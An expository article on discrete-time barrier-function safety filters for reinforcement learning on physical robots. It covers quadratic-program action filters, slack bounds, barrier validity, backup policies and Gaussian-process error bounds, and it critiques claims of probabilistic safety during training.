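# Discrete-time barrier-function safety layers in reinforcement learning training

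## Reinforcement learning at a fixed control rate, and what a safety layer adds

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program called the agent observes the state of a system (for a robot, its joint positions and velocities), picks an action such as a motor torque, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many trials, it adjusts its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to collect more reward. A safety layer is a second program that sits between the agent and the machine. It predicts the state each proposed action would lead to. If that state is far enough from unsafe states, the layer passes the action on; otherwise, it substitutes the nearest action that keeps enough distance. The layers described here measure that distance with a barrier function and are called "discrete-time" because they run their check once per decision.

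Safety layers are needed during training because a robot may fail many times before it succeeds, and those failures can break a real robot. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) notes that most successes of reinforcement learning in physical control have stayed in simulation for this reason.

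### One decision every Δt

Textbook reinforcement learning divides time into discrete steps. Time passes continuously for a physical machine, so an engineer has to choose the length of a step, called the control interval Δt. At the start of each interval, the controller reads the state and the policy outputs an action. The actuators hold that action constant until the next decision, which is called a zero-order hold. The agent then receives its reward and the new state, and the learning algorithm updates the policy after a batch of these records.

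Most robots run at one fixed rate. *TARC* (Sukhija, Treven et al., 2025) used a maximum of 30 decisions per second for a radio-controlled car and 50 for a four-legged robot, so at those rates Δt is about 33 and 20 milliseconds. A car moving at 3 metres per second travels about 10 centimetres in 33 milliseconds, all under the action chosen at the start of the interval. Simulators use even shorter time steps. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner et al., 2025) trained a humanoid robot's policy at 50 decisions per second with a simulator step of 0.005 seconds, so each action lasts four simulator steps.

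A simulator can pause while the agent computes, but a real machine keeps moving, as De Asis and Sutton (2024) note at the start of their analysis in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a robot for reinforcement learning research whose software adjusts a waiting time in every cycle to keep the step frequency constant. As a result, the delay between command and observation varies. De Asis and Sutton imitated worse timing in a simulated servo motor by adding random jitter to target intervals of 40 to 120 milliseconds, plus a one per cent chance of an interval lasting about a full second, as after a communication error. A safety guarantee that treats Δt as exact does not cover such a long interval.

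Deciding more often takes more computation and can also make learning harder. De Asis and Sutton cite a 2019 result from Tallec and colleagues that the estimated value of taking a particular action converges to the value of the state itself as the interval between decisions shrinks towards zero. An action that lasts an instant changes almost nothing, so the agent can hardly tell a good one from a bad one. De Asis and Sutton also cite earlier work by Munos, who showed that the variance of policy gradients, which many algorithms use to improve the policy, can become infinite in the same limit. Sukhija and colleagues instead let the policy choose how long to hold each action. Their quadruped decided 16.7 times per second while standing still and up to 50 times when somebody pushed it, and across their tests the method matched fixed high-rate controllers at less than half the rate. A safety layer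 therefore often has to work with an interval chosen for reasons other than safety.

### Why training is the dangerous part

Engineers can test a finished policy in simulation and decline to deploy it, but a policy in training changes with every update, so the machine keeps running versions that nobody has tested. Its actions are also partly random. An agent that always took the best action it knew could fail to find a better one, so during training it samples actions from a probability distribution. Yang and colleagues, for instance, sample during training but use the mean of the distribution after deployment. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute unsafe actions in training to this need to explore.

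A large penalty subtracted from the reward for every crash can discourage crashes, but the agent learns about the penalty only by crashing. Even then, the penalty only makes similar actions less likely at the next update. Cheng and colleagues conclude more generally that an agent without a model must learn safety from interaction, and so may act unsafely in its first interactions. A penalty that grows as the machine nears an obstacle gives earlier warning, but it also works through the next update and doesn't change the current action. Yang and colleagues add that the outcome often depends on how heavily the designer weights the penalty, though they keep a reward term alongside their safety layer to teach the policy to need fewer corrections.

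Guerrier and colleagues classify safety constraints by how strong a guarantee they give. Soft constraints encourage safe behaviour, typically through the reward. Hard constraints change the action before it reaches the machine, and probabilistic constraints limit the chance of a violation. A barrier-function layer is a hard constraint if its model of the system is exact and a probabilistic one if part of the model comes from data.

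A safety layer can prevent the first crash because, unlike a model-free agent, it predicts the next state. To do this, it needs a nominal model, which is at least a rough version of the system's dynamics that the designer supplies in advance. Ohnishi, Wang and colleagues (*Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation*, 2018) regard violations as inevitable without a nominal model, and aim instead to bring the system back to safety after a violation.

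### A cart, a wall and a margin

A cart runs on a straight track with a wall at the end, and h is the signed distance in metres from its bumper to the wall: positive in front of the wall, zero at contact and negative beyond it. The safe set consists of all positions in front of the wall, including contact. This makes h a barrier function, which is a function of the state that is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. Safety means forward invariance, so a cart that starts in the safe set stays in it.

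Suppose the agent sets the cart's speed directly. Forbidding every approach to the wall would keep the cart safe and also useless. The continuous-time barrier condition is more permissive:

dh/dt ≥ −α h

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and α, the continuous-time rate, limits how fast the margin may shrink relative to its current size. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of h on the right.) With α = 2 per second, the cart may approach at 4 metres per second from 2 metres away, at 0.2 metres per second from 0.1 metres away, and at zero speed at contact. If the cart obeys the condition at every instant, its margin decays exponentially at worst and so never falls below zero.

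The safe set is harder to define when the agent controls the cart's braking force instead of its speed. If h measures only distance, a cart ten centimetres from the wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second still has a positive h, but no ordinary brake will stop it in time. The safe set has to exclude such states, so h has to depend on speed as well as distance. Cheng and colleagues assume that the method is given a valid safe set, one the available actions can always keep the system inside, and they note that computing such sets is difficult.

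The other difficulty is that the condition constrains the speed at every instant, while an agent with a zero-order hold keeps its input fixed between decisions. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) points out that a guarantee built on the condition relies on a controller that computes and applies its input continuously. Suppose the cart is one metre from the wall, where the limit is 2 metres per second, and the agent sets its speed to 2. The cart breaks the condition immediately after the decision, because the limit falls as the cart approaches the wall. After a tenth of a second, the cart is 80 centimetres away and the limit is 1.6, but it is still moving at 2. It hasn't hit the wall, and the next decision can slow it down. If the agent had held the same speed for half a second, the cart would have reached the wall.

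Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, write that preserving the guarantee would mean solving the layer's optimization problem "infinitely fast". In practice, the check certifies the first instant of each interval and typically guarantees nothing for the rest. The discrete-time barrier condition is one response. It drops the derivative and compares the current margin with the margin predicted at the next decision. This suits an agent that acts in discrete steps, but Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, stress that discrete-time designs explicitly guarantee safety only at the sampling instants, and the system can leave the safe set in between. Sample-time safety means staying in the safe set at the decision instants,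 and inter-sample safety means staying in it between them as well.

### The nearest safe action, and a prediction with error bars

The safety layer usually solves a quadratic program to change the proposed action as little as possible. The program finds the point nearest to the proposed action that satisfies a set of linear constraints. For a robot moving on a flat floor, the action could be a velocity, which is a point in a plane. Near an obstacle, the barrier condition restricts the robot to velocities on one side of a straight line in that plane. A proposed velocity on the allowed side passes unchanged. Otherwise, the program moves it to the nearest point on the line, which reduces the robot's speed towards the obstacle but keeps its sideways motion. Motor limits add more lines.

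The constraint is linear in the action when the action enters the equations of motion linearly. Guerrier and colleagues say most barrier methods assume such systems because fast numerical solvers exist for the resulting optimization problem. With a single constraint and no motor limits, the solution is a short formula. Yang and colleagues use that formula to avoid running a solver at every step in each of their 4,096 parallel simulated environments.

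The quality of the check depends on its nominal model, which may leave out friction or the flexing of a robot's parts. Cheng and colleagues estimate what the model misses, the residual, with a Gaussian process, a regression method that gives a best estimate and a measure of its uncertainty for each query. If the cart's track has an unmapped slope, the method uses past runs to estimate how far the slope pushes the cart at each position. The uncertainty is small where the cart has often been and large on track it has never visited. Two standard deviations either side of the estimate give roughly a 95 per cent interval, and the layer can plan for the least favourable value in it. The cart then keeps more distance where the uncertainty is large, and can move more freely as data accumulate.

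### From walking robots to learning agents

Control theorists first developed these barrier functions for continuous time. In *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, Agrawal and Sreenath (2017) extended them to discrete time to steer a two-legged robot among moving obstacles. The quadratic program used in continuous time generally becomes a nonlinear program in discrete time, which is harder to solve in real time. Agrawal and Sreenath worked with a known model and did not include a learning agent.

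Ohnishi and colleagues introduced learning by combining a discrete-time barrier condition with a model that keeps adapting while the robot runs. They tested the method in quadrotor simulations and then on a real brushbot, a small robot that moves by vibrating on brushes and whose dynamics are unknown and change over time. They dropped the requirement that the system start inside the safe set, because their condition makes a state outside the set move back towards it.

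Cheng and colleagues then put the barrier layer around standard model-free algorithms and described this as the first such combination for nonlinear control systems. They used only barrier functions that are linear in the state plus a constant, which turns the discrete-time check back into a quadratic program. They tested the method in simulation on a pendulum and a line of cars.

Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, see a decisive shift in this field since 2017 from model-based to model-free learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the discrete-time condition especially natural for reinforcement learning, though the choice of condition is still open in practice. Yang and colleagues, for example, state their goal in discrete time but enforce the continuous-time inequality during training. They prove that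 the error becomes small as Δt does.

### What a claim of safety during training must specify

Cheng and colleagues write that their algorithm "maintains safety during the entire learning process". Read literally, this rules out every training-time violation, meaning any exit from the safe set while the agent is still learning. Their theorem is narrower, and how much narrower depends on the instants at which it holds, the model it assumes, and the probability with which it holds.

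The theorem applies only to the states at each decision step, so it does not cover the motion between steps. Yang and colleagues explicitly state the same limit and enforce forward invariance only at sample times.

The theorem's model is the nominal model plus the residual, and the proof assumes that the true residual lies inside the interval the Gaussian process predicts. It also assumes that every state in the safe set has an action that meets the barrier condition. Where no such action exists, the guarantee holds at best for a larger set, which includes some states the designer had declared unsafe.

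The probability is 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the residual falls outside its predicted interval. Whether this probability applies to each prediction or to the whole of training matters a great deal. If δ is 0.05 for each prediction, the residual will fall outside its interval about ten times in an episode of 200 decisions. This does no harm far from the boundary, but a machine that explores near the boundary has little margin for error.

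## The one-step barrier condition and the action filter built on it

The discrete-time barrier condition limits how much the safety margin may shrink between one decision and the next:

h(s_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η) h(s_t)

Here s_t is the state at decision t. The decay parameter η, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin that the system may lose in one control interval. With η = 0.2, a robot one metre from a wall must be at least 80 centimetres away at the next decision and at least 64 centimetres away at the one after.

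### Why checking one step is enough

Suppose the system starts in the safe set, so h(s_0) ≥ 0, and every executed action meets the condition. Then the margin can shrink no faster than geometrically:

h(s_t) ≥ (1 − η)^t h(s_0)

The proof is by induction. At t = 0 the two sides are equal. If the bound holds at decision t, multiplying it by the non-negative number 1 − η gives (1 − η) h(s_t) ≥ (1 − η)^{t+1} h(s_0). The barrier condition gives h(s_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η) h(s_t), so the bound also holds at t + 1. Its right side is never negative, so the system is in the safe set at every decision instant. *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (Usevitch, Paredes Salazar and Goel, 2025) proves the same result for matrix-valued barriers, with the smallest eigenvalue as the margin.

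The bound is also useful when the system starts outside the safe set. If h(s_0) is negative and η is above zero, the factor (1 − η)^t shrinks the deficit towards zero. Ohnishi and colleagues use this property to bring a system back after a violation.

At η = 0 the margin can never shrink. A robot that starts two metres from a wall stays at least two metres away, and the agent learns nothing about the space in between. At η = 1 the condition requires only that the next state be safe, so the robot may use up its whole margin in one interval and arrive exactly at the boundary. Ohnishi and colleagues chose η = 0.01 for a simulated quadrotor that made a decision every 0.02 seconds. It needed at least 69 decisions, or about 1.4 seconds, to halve its distance from the edge of the permitted region. With η = 0.2 it could have done so in four. (What a given η permits per second therefore depends on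 the control rate.)

A small η leaves a margin for model errors but slows exploration near the boundary, which is a drawback if the best behaviour lies there. With a large η, the filter starts correcting the policy later and has to make larger corrections.

### The filter as a quadratic program

Cheng and colleagues write the dynamics as

s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + g(s_t) a_t + d(s_t)

The nominal model supplies f, the next state if the action is zero, and g, the effect of the action; d is the residual. Such dynamics are "control-affine", which means that doubling the action doubles its effect on the next state. The barrier function is affine too: h(s) = pᵀs + q. Substituting the dynamics into the barrier condition gives

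pᵀf(s_t) + pᵀg(s_t) a_t + pᵀd(s_t) + q ≥ (1 − η) h(s_t)

The layer knows s_t when it runs the check, so it can calculate every term except the ones with a_t and d. For d it inserts d*, the least favourable value in the interval that a Gaussian process predicts. That leaves a linear inequality in the action, and the filter looks for the action a nearest to the proposed action a_prop that satisfies it:

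minimize ‖a − a_prop‖² + K ε

subject to pᵀ(f(s_t) + g(s_t) a + d*) + q ≥ (1 − η) h(s_t) − ε

and a_low ≤ a ≤ a_high, ε ≥ 0

The objective is quadratic and every constraint is linear, so this is a quadratic program. (Cheng and colleagues minimize the length of the correction without squaring it, which gives the same action whenever ε is zero.) The bounds a_low and a_high are the motors' limits. The slack variable ε lets the filter violate the barrier condition when no available action satisfies it, so the program always has a solution. Its weight K is very large, for example 10^12, and Cheng and colleagues report that the exact value hardly matters.

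The printed program omits the constraint ε ≥ 0, but the method needs it. If ε could be negative, the filter could lower its objective by making the margin larger than required. With a weight of 10^12 on ε, it would then push away from the boundary as hard as the motors allow at every step, whatever the policy proposed.

For a worked example, take a cart at position x = 0.9 metres with a wall at x = 1. The agent sets the velocity v, the interval is 0.1 seconds, and η is 0.2. The margin is h = 1 − x = 0.1, and the next position is x + vΔt. The condition becomes

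1 − (0.9 + 0.1 v) ≥ 0.8 × 0.1

or v ≤ 0.2 metres per second. If the policy proposes 1.0, the filter executes 0.2. The cart moves to 0.92, where the limit is 0.16, and it can keep approaching the wall without ever reaching it. With η = 1, the proposed velocity of 1.0 would have passed unchanged and put the cart exactly at the wall by the next decision.

### Curved barriers

An affine barrier suits a straight wall, but most obstacles have other shapes. Suppose a robot on a flat floor must avoid a round pillar with centre c and radius r. A natural barrier is h(s) = ‖s − c‖² − r², which is positive outside the pillar. The next position is still linear in the velocity, but h is quadratic in position, so the barrier condition forbids a disc of velocities and allows all others. The robot may pass on the left or the right, but the average of two such velocities can lead into the pillar. The allowed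 set is therefore non-convex, and a solver may return a solution that is only locally optimal.

Usevitch and colleagues give the general rule that, for control-affine dynamics, the filter's constraints are convex if and only if every h is concave, meaning flat or curved downwards. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) relies on the same property to make its safety filter solvable. For instance, the function h(s) = r² − ‖s‖², which describes staying inside a round arena, is concave. The allowed velocities then form a disc, and standard solvers can reliably find the nearest point in it, although the problem is no longer a quadratic program because the constraint is quadratic.

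In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021) object that Cheng and colleagues' filter is a quadratic program only for affine barriers, which in collision avoidance can describe only flat-faced (polytopic) obstacles. Emam and colleagues instead use the continuous-time condition, which contains only the derivative of h. This derivative is linear in the action however curved h is. They rely on solving the program often enough to stay safe between solutions.

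The restriction is even tighter than the objection suggests. Cheng and colleagues require several affine barriers to hold at once, which can keep a robot inside a region with flat faces, such as a rectangular room, but can't keep it out of a rectangular box in the middle of the room. To avoid the box, the robot only has to be on the outer side of one of its four faces. *Convex Safety Filtering via Spectral Selection for Nonconvex Safe Sets* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2026) attributes the non-convexity to requiring at least one condition to hold rather than all of them. Its filter uses the current state to select the conditions to enforce, which makes the constraint convex.

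At each decision, Usevitch and colleagues find the point of the obstacle nearest to the robot, draw a plane through that point at right angles to the line from the robot, and move the plane a small buffer distance towards the robot. The filter treats the plane as a wall for that one decision. The robot is always at least as far from a convex obstacle as it is from such a plane, so the induction still works when the plane moves at the next decision. The original condition compares only the start and end of a step, so it would accept a velocity high enough to land the robot on the far side of the pillar. The plane also rules this out for a robot that moves in a straight line between decisions.

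Ohnishi and colleagues replace the curved condition with a stricter convex one. If the slope of h changes by at most ν per unit of distance, a step Δs changes h by at least ∇h·Δs − (ν/2)‖Δs‖². They require this lower bound to satisfy the barrier condition, with a small extra margin for model error. The filter therefore rejects some safe actions, especially those that produce long steps.

A filter can also stay safe without finding the nearest safe action, because safety comes from meeting the barrier condition. The quadratic program keeps changes to the policy's actions as small as possible. In *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, Squires, Odom and Kira (2025) studied systems in which even the dynamics are non-convex in the action. They tested several approximate corrections in simulation and recorded no safety violations with any of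 them, and the agents performed about as well as the best baselines. This held even for a correction that ignored the proposed action.

### How far a missed condition can let the system drift

When the filter uses slack, the induction above no longer applies. Cheng and colleagues prove that the system then stays in a somewhat larger set, provided the slack has a limit. Suppose the filter never misses the condition by more than ε:

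h(s_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η) h(s_t) − ε

Add ε/η to both sides. On the right, −ε + ε/η equals (1 − η) ε/η, so

h(s_{t+1}) + ε/η ≥ (1 − η) (h(s_t) + ε/η)

The shifted function h + ε/η therefore meets the original barrier condition without a slack term. By the same induction, a system that starts with h ≥ −ε/η stays there.

With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.2, the limit is h = −0.05. If h is a distance in metres, the system can end up five centimetres past the boundary even though no single step misses the condition by more than one centimetre. If the system starts on the boundary and misses by ε at every step, h falls to −0.01, then −0.018, then −0.0244, and approaches −0.05. With η = 0.01, the same misses could add up to one metre. A small η, though it looks cautious, weakens the pull back towards the safe set, so repeated misses accumulate for longer.

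The lemma requires the limit on ε to hold throughout the enlarged set, including the states with h between −ε/η and zero, because the system may now visit them. For example, a cart might need a slack of at most 0.01 anywhere in front of a line but 0.03 beyond it, where the track slopes downhill. The bound of −0.05 then fails. Recalculating with 0.03 gives −0.15, but the track may be even steeper there. A designer who measures slack only at safe states can't rule this out.

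The form of the penalty also matters. Cheng and colleagues add K ε to the objective, while Emam and colleagues penalize the square of the slack. In the wall example, a slack of ε raises the velocity limit from 0.2 to 0.2 + 10ε. With a linear penalty and any K above 16, the optimal slack is exactly zero. With a squared penalty of weight l, it is ε = 8/(100 + l), which is small for a large l but never zero. A squared penalty therefore relaxes the barrier condition slightly whenever the filter intervenes, even if an action exists that fully satisfies it.

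### A barrier has to be valid

A barrier is valid if every safe state has an available action that meets the condition. The safety guarantee assumes validity, and Cheng and colleagues include it in their definition of a barrier function. Validity depends on what the motors and brakes can do as well as on the shape of the safe set, so a function that correctly separates safe states from unsafe ones can still be invalid.

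Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. Let h be its distance from the wall, with η = 0.2 and Δt = 0.1 seconds. If the policy holds the speed constant, the car covers one metre per interval. When the car is 5 metres from the wall, the condition requires h to be at least 4 metres at the next decision, and it will be exactly 4 metres. The filter has still not intervened, although the car has been unable to stop in time since it passed the 10-metre mark.

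When the car is 4 metres from the wall, the condition requires it to be at least 3.2 metres away at the next step. Full braking shortens the car's path by only 2.5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, which leaves it 3.025 metres away. The filter therefore has to use a slack of 0.175, then 0.32, 0.455 and 0.58 at the next three decisions. The car hits the wall at about 7.7 metres per second in the interval after the following decision, even though the filter found an optimal solution to every program.

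The remedy is to subtract the stopping distance from the margin:

h = D − v²/(2b)

where D is the distance from the wall, v the speed and b the maximum braking rate. Under full braking, D and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so h stays constant. Full braking therefore always meets the condition when h ≥ 0, and the barrier is valid. The filter now starts to slow the car 14 metres from the wall instead of 4.

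This barrier is curved, so it doesn't fit Cheng and colleagues' quadratic program. The affine barrier h = D − 2v does fit, and it is valid for speeds up to 10 metres per second because full braking reduces 2v by one metre per interval while the car covers at most 0.975 metres. But it keeps a car at 10 metres per second at least 20 metres from the wall, twice the distance it needs to stop.

A position-based barrier can also fail to account for heading. Ohnishi and colleagues describe a vehicle that can't move sideways and is heading straight for the edge of its region. It may not be able to turn inwards in time, so they subtract from the barrier a term that grows as the vehicle's heading turns away from the interior. The vehicle then has to turn before it reaches the edge.

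Valid barriers can also conflict. A car between a wall ahead and a truck close behind may be able to brake for the wall or accelerate away from the truck, but it can't do both. Squires and colleagues prove that the minimum of two barriers is itself a barrier if, at every state, a single action meets both barriers' conditions.

### Building a valid barrier from a way out

Each sequence of actions the machine could take from a state produces a path with a smallest safety margin. The least restrictive valid barrier assigns the state the largest of these smallest margins. The machine can stay safe forever from exactly those states where this value is non-negative. He, Shi and colleagues (2025) use this construction, with the signs reversed, in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*. They consider it nearly impossible to compute accurately for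 general nonlinear systems and approximate it with reinforcement learning. They note that the learning error may be unbounded, so the result carries no formal guarantee.

Squires and colleagues fix one evasive manoeuvre in advance, which makes the problem manageable. The barrier value of a state is then the smallest margin the machine would have if it began the manoeuvre now and continued it indefinitely. After one step of the manoeuvre, the machine is still on the same path, so the smallest margin over the rest of it can't be lower. An action that meets the condition therefore always exists, and the motors can deliver it because the designer chose a manoeuvre within their limits. For the car, the manoeuvre is full braking, and the barrier value is again D − v²/(2b).

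For a fixed-wing aircraft, Squires and colleagues use a pull-up with level wings. The altitude part of their barrier is the height above the permitted floor minus an upper estimate of the height lost before the aircraft levels out. Other parts cover stalling, excessive speed and pitch. The pull-up satisfies all these conditions at once if the engine and wings meet the stated limits.

Relying on one fixed manoeuvre usually makes the safe set smaller than necessary. Rabiee and Hoagg combined several backup policies, each of which can hold the system indefinitely in a small region called a backup set. A state counts as safe if at least one policy would bring the system into that policy's backup set within a fixed time without leaving the safe region. Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, added a neural network as another backup policy and trained it to enlarge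 the set of safe states while the main agent learned its task.

An untrained network doesn't endanger the system in this scheme. The filter first simulates the path the network would produce from a given state, and relies on the network there only if the path stays in the safe region and reaches a backup set. A poor network therefore adds no states to the safe set, which still includes those covered by the original backup policies. Rabiee and Safari update the network only between episodes, so the safe set can't shrink during an episode.

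The method was tested on a simulated pendulum with limited torque. The reward was highest at an angle of 0.8 radians from upright, which lay outside the set that two hand-designed backup policies could certify. Without a filter, the learning agent left the safe set several times. With a filter based on the two fixed policies, it had no violations but couldn't reach the best angle. Adding the learned backup policy enlarged the certified set to include that angle, again with no violations, and led to higher rewards.

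The pendulum is a fairly easy test because its motor is strong enough to hold it still at any angle. The method also needs a model that stays accurate over the whole backup path instead of a single step. Its theory is in continuous time, so the guarantee depends on a short enough control interval.

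## Gaussian-process models of the unknown dynamics

The action filter needs a value for the residual d, which Cheng and colleagues estimate from the machine's own records. Each decision leaves a record of the state, the executed action and the next state, and rearranging the dynamics turns that record into one measurement of the residual:

y_t = s_{t+1} − f(s_t) − g(s_t) a_t

Suppose the cart starts at 0.5 metres, drives at 1 metre per second for a tenth of a second and arrives at 0.606 metres. The nominal model predicts 0.6, so the residual is 0.006 metres towards the wall. The residual has to be calculated from the executed action, because using the proposed action would make every correction by the safety layer look like a disturbance.

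### From measurements to an interval

A Gaussian process extends these measurements to states the cart hasn't visited. It relies on a kernel k(s, s′), a function that sets how closely the residuals at two states should resemble each other. A common kernel falls off smoothly with distance:

k(s, s′) = σ₀² exp(−‖s − s′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here σ₀ is the typical size of the residual before any data arrive, and the length scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which it changes. Given n measurements in a vector y, the estimate at a new state s* has the mean and variance

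μ(s*) = k*ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ y

σ²(s*) = k(s*, s*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k*

The matrix K holds the kernel values between all pairs of measured states, the vector k* holds those between s* and each measured state, and σ_n² is the variance of the measurement noise. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, and the variance is the prior variance at s* minus the reduction due to the measurements.

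With σ₀ = 0.01, σ_n = 0.002 and ℓ = 0.2 metres, the formulas give a mean of 0.0058 and a standard deviation of 0.002 at the point where the cart took the single measurement of 0.006 metres. About 24 centimetres further along, where the kernel has fallen to half its peak, the mean is 0.0029 and the standard deviation is 0.0087. Much further away, the mean returns to zero, which is the nominal model's prediction, and the standard deviation returns to 0.01.

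The mean depends on the measured values y, but the variance does not. A residual ten times larger than expected shifts the mean and leaves σ unchanged, unless the designer re-estimates the kernel's parameters. If the length scale ℓ is too long, the interval becomes narrow at states where the data provide little information, and the measured values won't widen it.

Inverting the matrix takes time proportional to n³, so doubling the data makes it take eight times as long. Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem by refitting between episodes on only the latest batch of about 1,000 points. At 200 decisions per episode, a batch covers about five episodes. If the agent stops visiting one end of the track, the data from there drop out of the batch and σ there grows back towards σ₀. Cheng and colleagues also mention sparse and local Gaussian processes as alternatives, and would accept any model with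 a usable uncertainty bound.

Their printed algorithm first fits the Gaussian process after the first episode. During that episode, the safety layer has only the nominal model and the designer's guess at σ₀, so safety depends on that guess.

### The price of the margin

With the least favourable residual written out, the filter's constraint becomes

pᵀ(f(s_t) + g(s_t) a + μ(s_t)) − k_δ |p|ᵀσ(s_t) + q ≥ (1 − η) h(s_t) − ε

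The interval extends k_δ standard deviations on either side of the mean. The vector |p| contains the absolute values of the entries of p, and using it amounts to assuming that the errors in all state components are in the harmful direction at once.

In the wall example, the cart could lose 0.02 metres of margin in one interval, which limited its speed towards the wall to 0.2 metres per second. Suppose the Gaussian process predicts a drift of 0.004 metres towards the wall with σ = 0.003 metres, and k_δ is 2. The drift reduces the 0.02-metre allowance by 0.004 metres, and the uncertainty term k_δσ reduces it by another 0.006. The remaining 0.01 metres permits 0.1 metres per second, half the earlier limit.

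The margin also keeps the cart away from part of the track. If the real drift is exactly 0.004, a cart that always drives at its limit settles 0.006/0.2 = 0.03 m from the wall, where the permitted loss η h equals the uncertainty k_δσ. It can't collect data closer to the wall, so the interval there shrinks only as far as the kernel carries over information from neighbouring positions.

When the barrier involves several components, the sum |p|ᵀσ gives a conservative margin. For a braking car with the barrier h = D − 2v, suppose σ is 0.003 metres for distance and 0.02 metres per second for speed. The margin is then 2 × (0.003 + 0.04) = 0.086 metres. If the two errors were independent, their combined standard deviation would be 0.040 metres, and a margin of 0.080 metres would be enough.

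### What "with probability 1 − δ" covers

Cheng and colleagues give k_δ = 2 for 95 per cent confidence. Their proof uses the interval to show that one transition meets the barrier condition with probability 1 − δ, then concludes that the safe set is forward invariant with the same probability. But forward invariance requires every transition to meet the condition, and the proof doesn't show that they all do with probability 1 − δ.

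*Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2022) calls this way of computing the error bound "incorrect" and warns that the bound can be too small, especially with little data. The paper promotes a rival method, but its objection holds for the claim about forward invariance. The interval is correct for a single state chosen in advance, as long as the residual behaves like a draw from a Gaussian process with the chosen kernel.

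How much the missing step matters depends on how correlated the errors are across steps. Only errors towards the wall do harm, and with k_δ = 2 the error exceeds the interval in that direction about 2.3 per cent of the time. If the errors at 200 steps were independent, all 200 would stay within that bound in only about one episode in a hundred.

A union bound corrects the calculation. The chance that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. Dividing 5 per cent equally among 200 steps allows each a 0.025 per cent chance of error, which requires a two-sided interval of about 3.7 standard deviations. In the wall example, this lowers the speed limit to 0.05 metres per second and increases the cart's closest distance to the wall from 3 centimetres to about 5.5.

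Doubling the control rate doubles the number of steps in the same episode but raises the multiplier only to about 3.8. Covering 1,000 episodes of 200 steps requires a multiplier of about 5.2. The multiplier grows slowly because Gaussian tails are thin, but the guarantee then depends on errors beyond 5.2 standard deviations occurring no more than about once in four million predictions, a rate too low to check on a batch of 1,000 points.

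The pointwise interval also applies only to a state fixed in advance, whereas the cart's position at step 50 depends on how the residual pushed it during the previous 49 steps. A strong unmodelled push towards the wall makes the cart more likely to reach states near the wall, where the push does damage. Refitting after every step would account for this, because the fit would include all the data from the path so far, but Cheng and colleagues refit only between episodes.

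### Errors that persist and errors that average out

In Cheng and colleagues' model, the residual is a fixed function of the state, and so is the error of the fitted mean until the next refit. If the Gaussian process underestimates the slope at one spot, it does so on every visit, so a cart that hovers near the wall for 50 steps meets roughly the same error 50 times. Any miss therefore repeats, but the episode contains far fewer than 200 separate chances of one, which makes the union bound pessimistic.

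If the true residual repeatedly falls outside the interval, the error acts like slack, so the limit of ε/η applies to it as well. If the residual lies 1 millimetre beyond the interval at every step and η is 0.2, the cart can end up at most 5 millimetres past the boundary. An error outside the interval therefore does not necessarily cause a crash. The risk depends on the size of the error as well as its probability, and the 95 per cent figure covers only the probability.

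A uniform error bound closes the gap properly because it covers all states at once, regardless of which ones the machine visits, how often or why. One way to get such a bound is to lay a fine grid over the states, as Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), whose work Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan recommend as more rigorous, do in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*. A union bound covers the grid points, and a Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function can change with distance, covers the states between them. For a one-metre track with a grid point every millimetre, the multiplier for 95 per cent is about 4.1, plus a small allowance for the states between grid points. A state with four components and 1,000 grid values for each has 10¹² grid points, but the multiplier is still only about 7.5. Each refit produces a new error function,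 so the 5 per cent chance of failure has to be shared among all the refits.

The grid argument still treats the residual as a random draw from the Gaussian process, although a real machine has one fixed set of dynamics. An alternative is to treat the residual as fixed and let only the measurement noise be random. Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2010), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved uniform bounds of this kind, and Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) tightened them in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*. With the measurements scaled so that the noise has size one, the later multiplier is

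B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Here γ measures how informative the data could be about the function, and B is an upper limit on the function's norm, a measure of its size and roughness relative to the kernel. For B = 2, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is about 7.3. The cart at 10 centimetres would then have to steer away from the wall at about 6 centimetres per second, partly to cancel the drift.

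The designer has to supply B, which concerns the same function that the data are supposed to reveal. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, derived less conservative bounds that can be evaluated on the actual data and that degrade gradually if the kernel is somewhat wrong, but these bounds still require B. Claiming a 95 per cent guarantee for a whole training run with k_δ = 2 requires a much stronger assumption than any of these results do.

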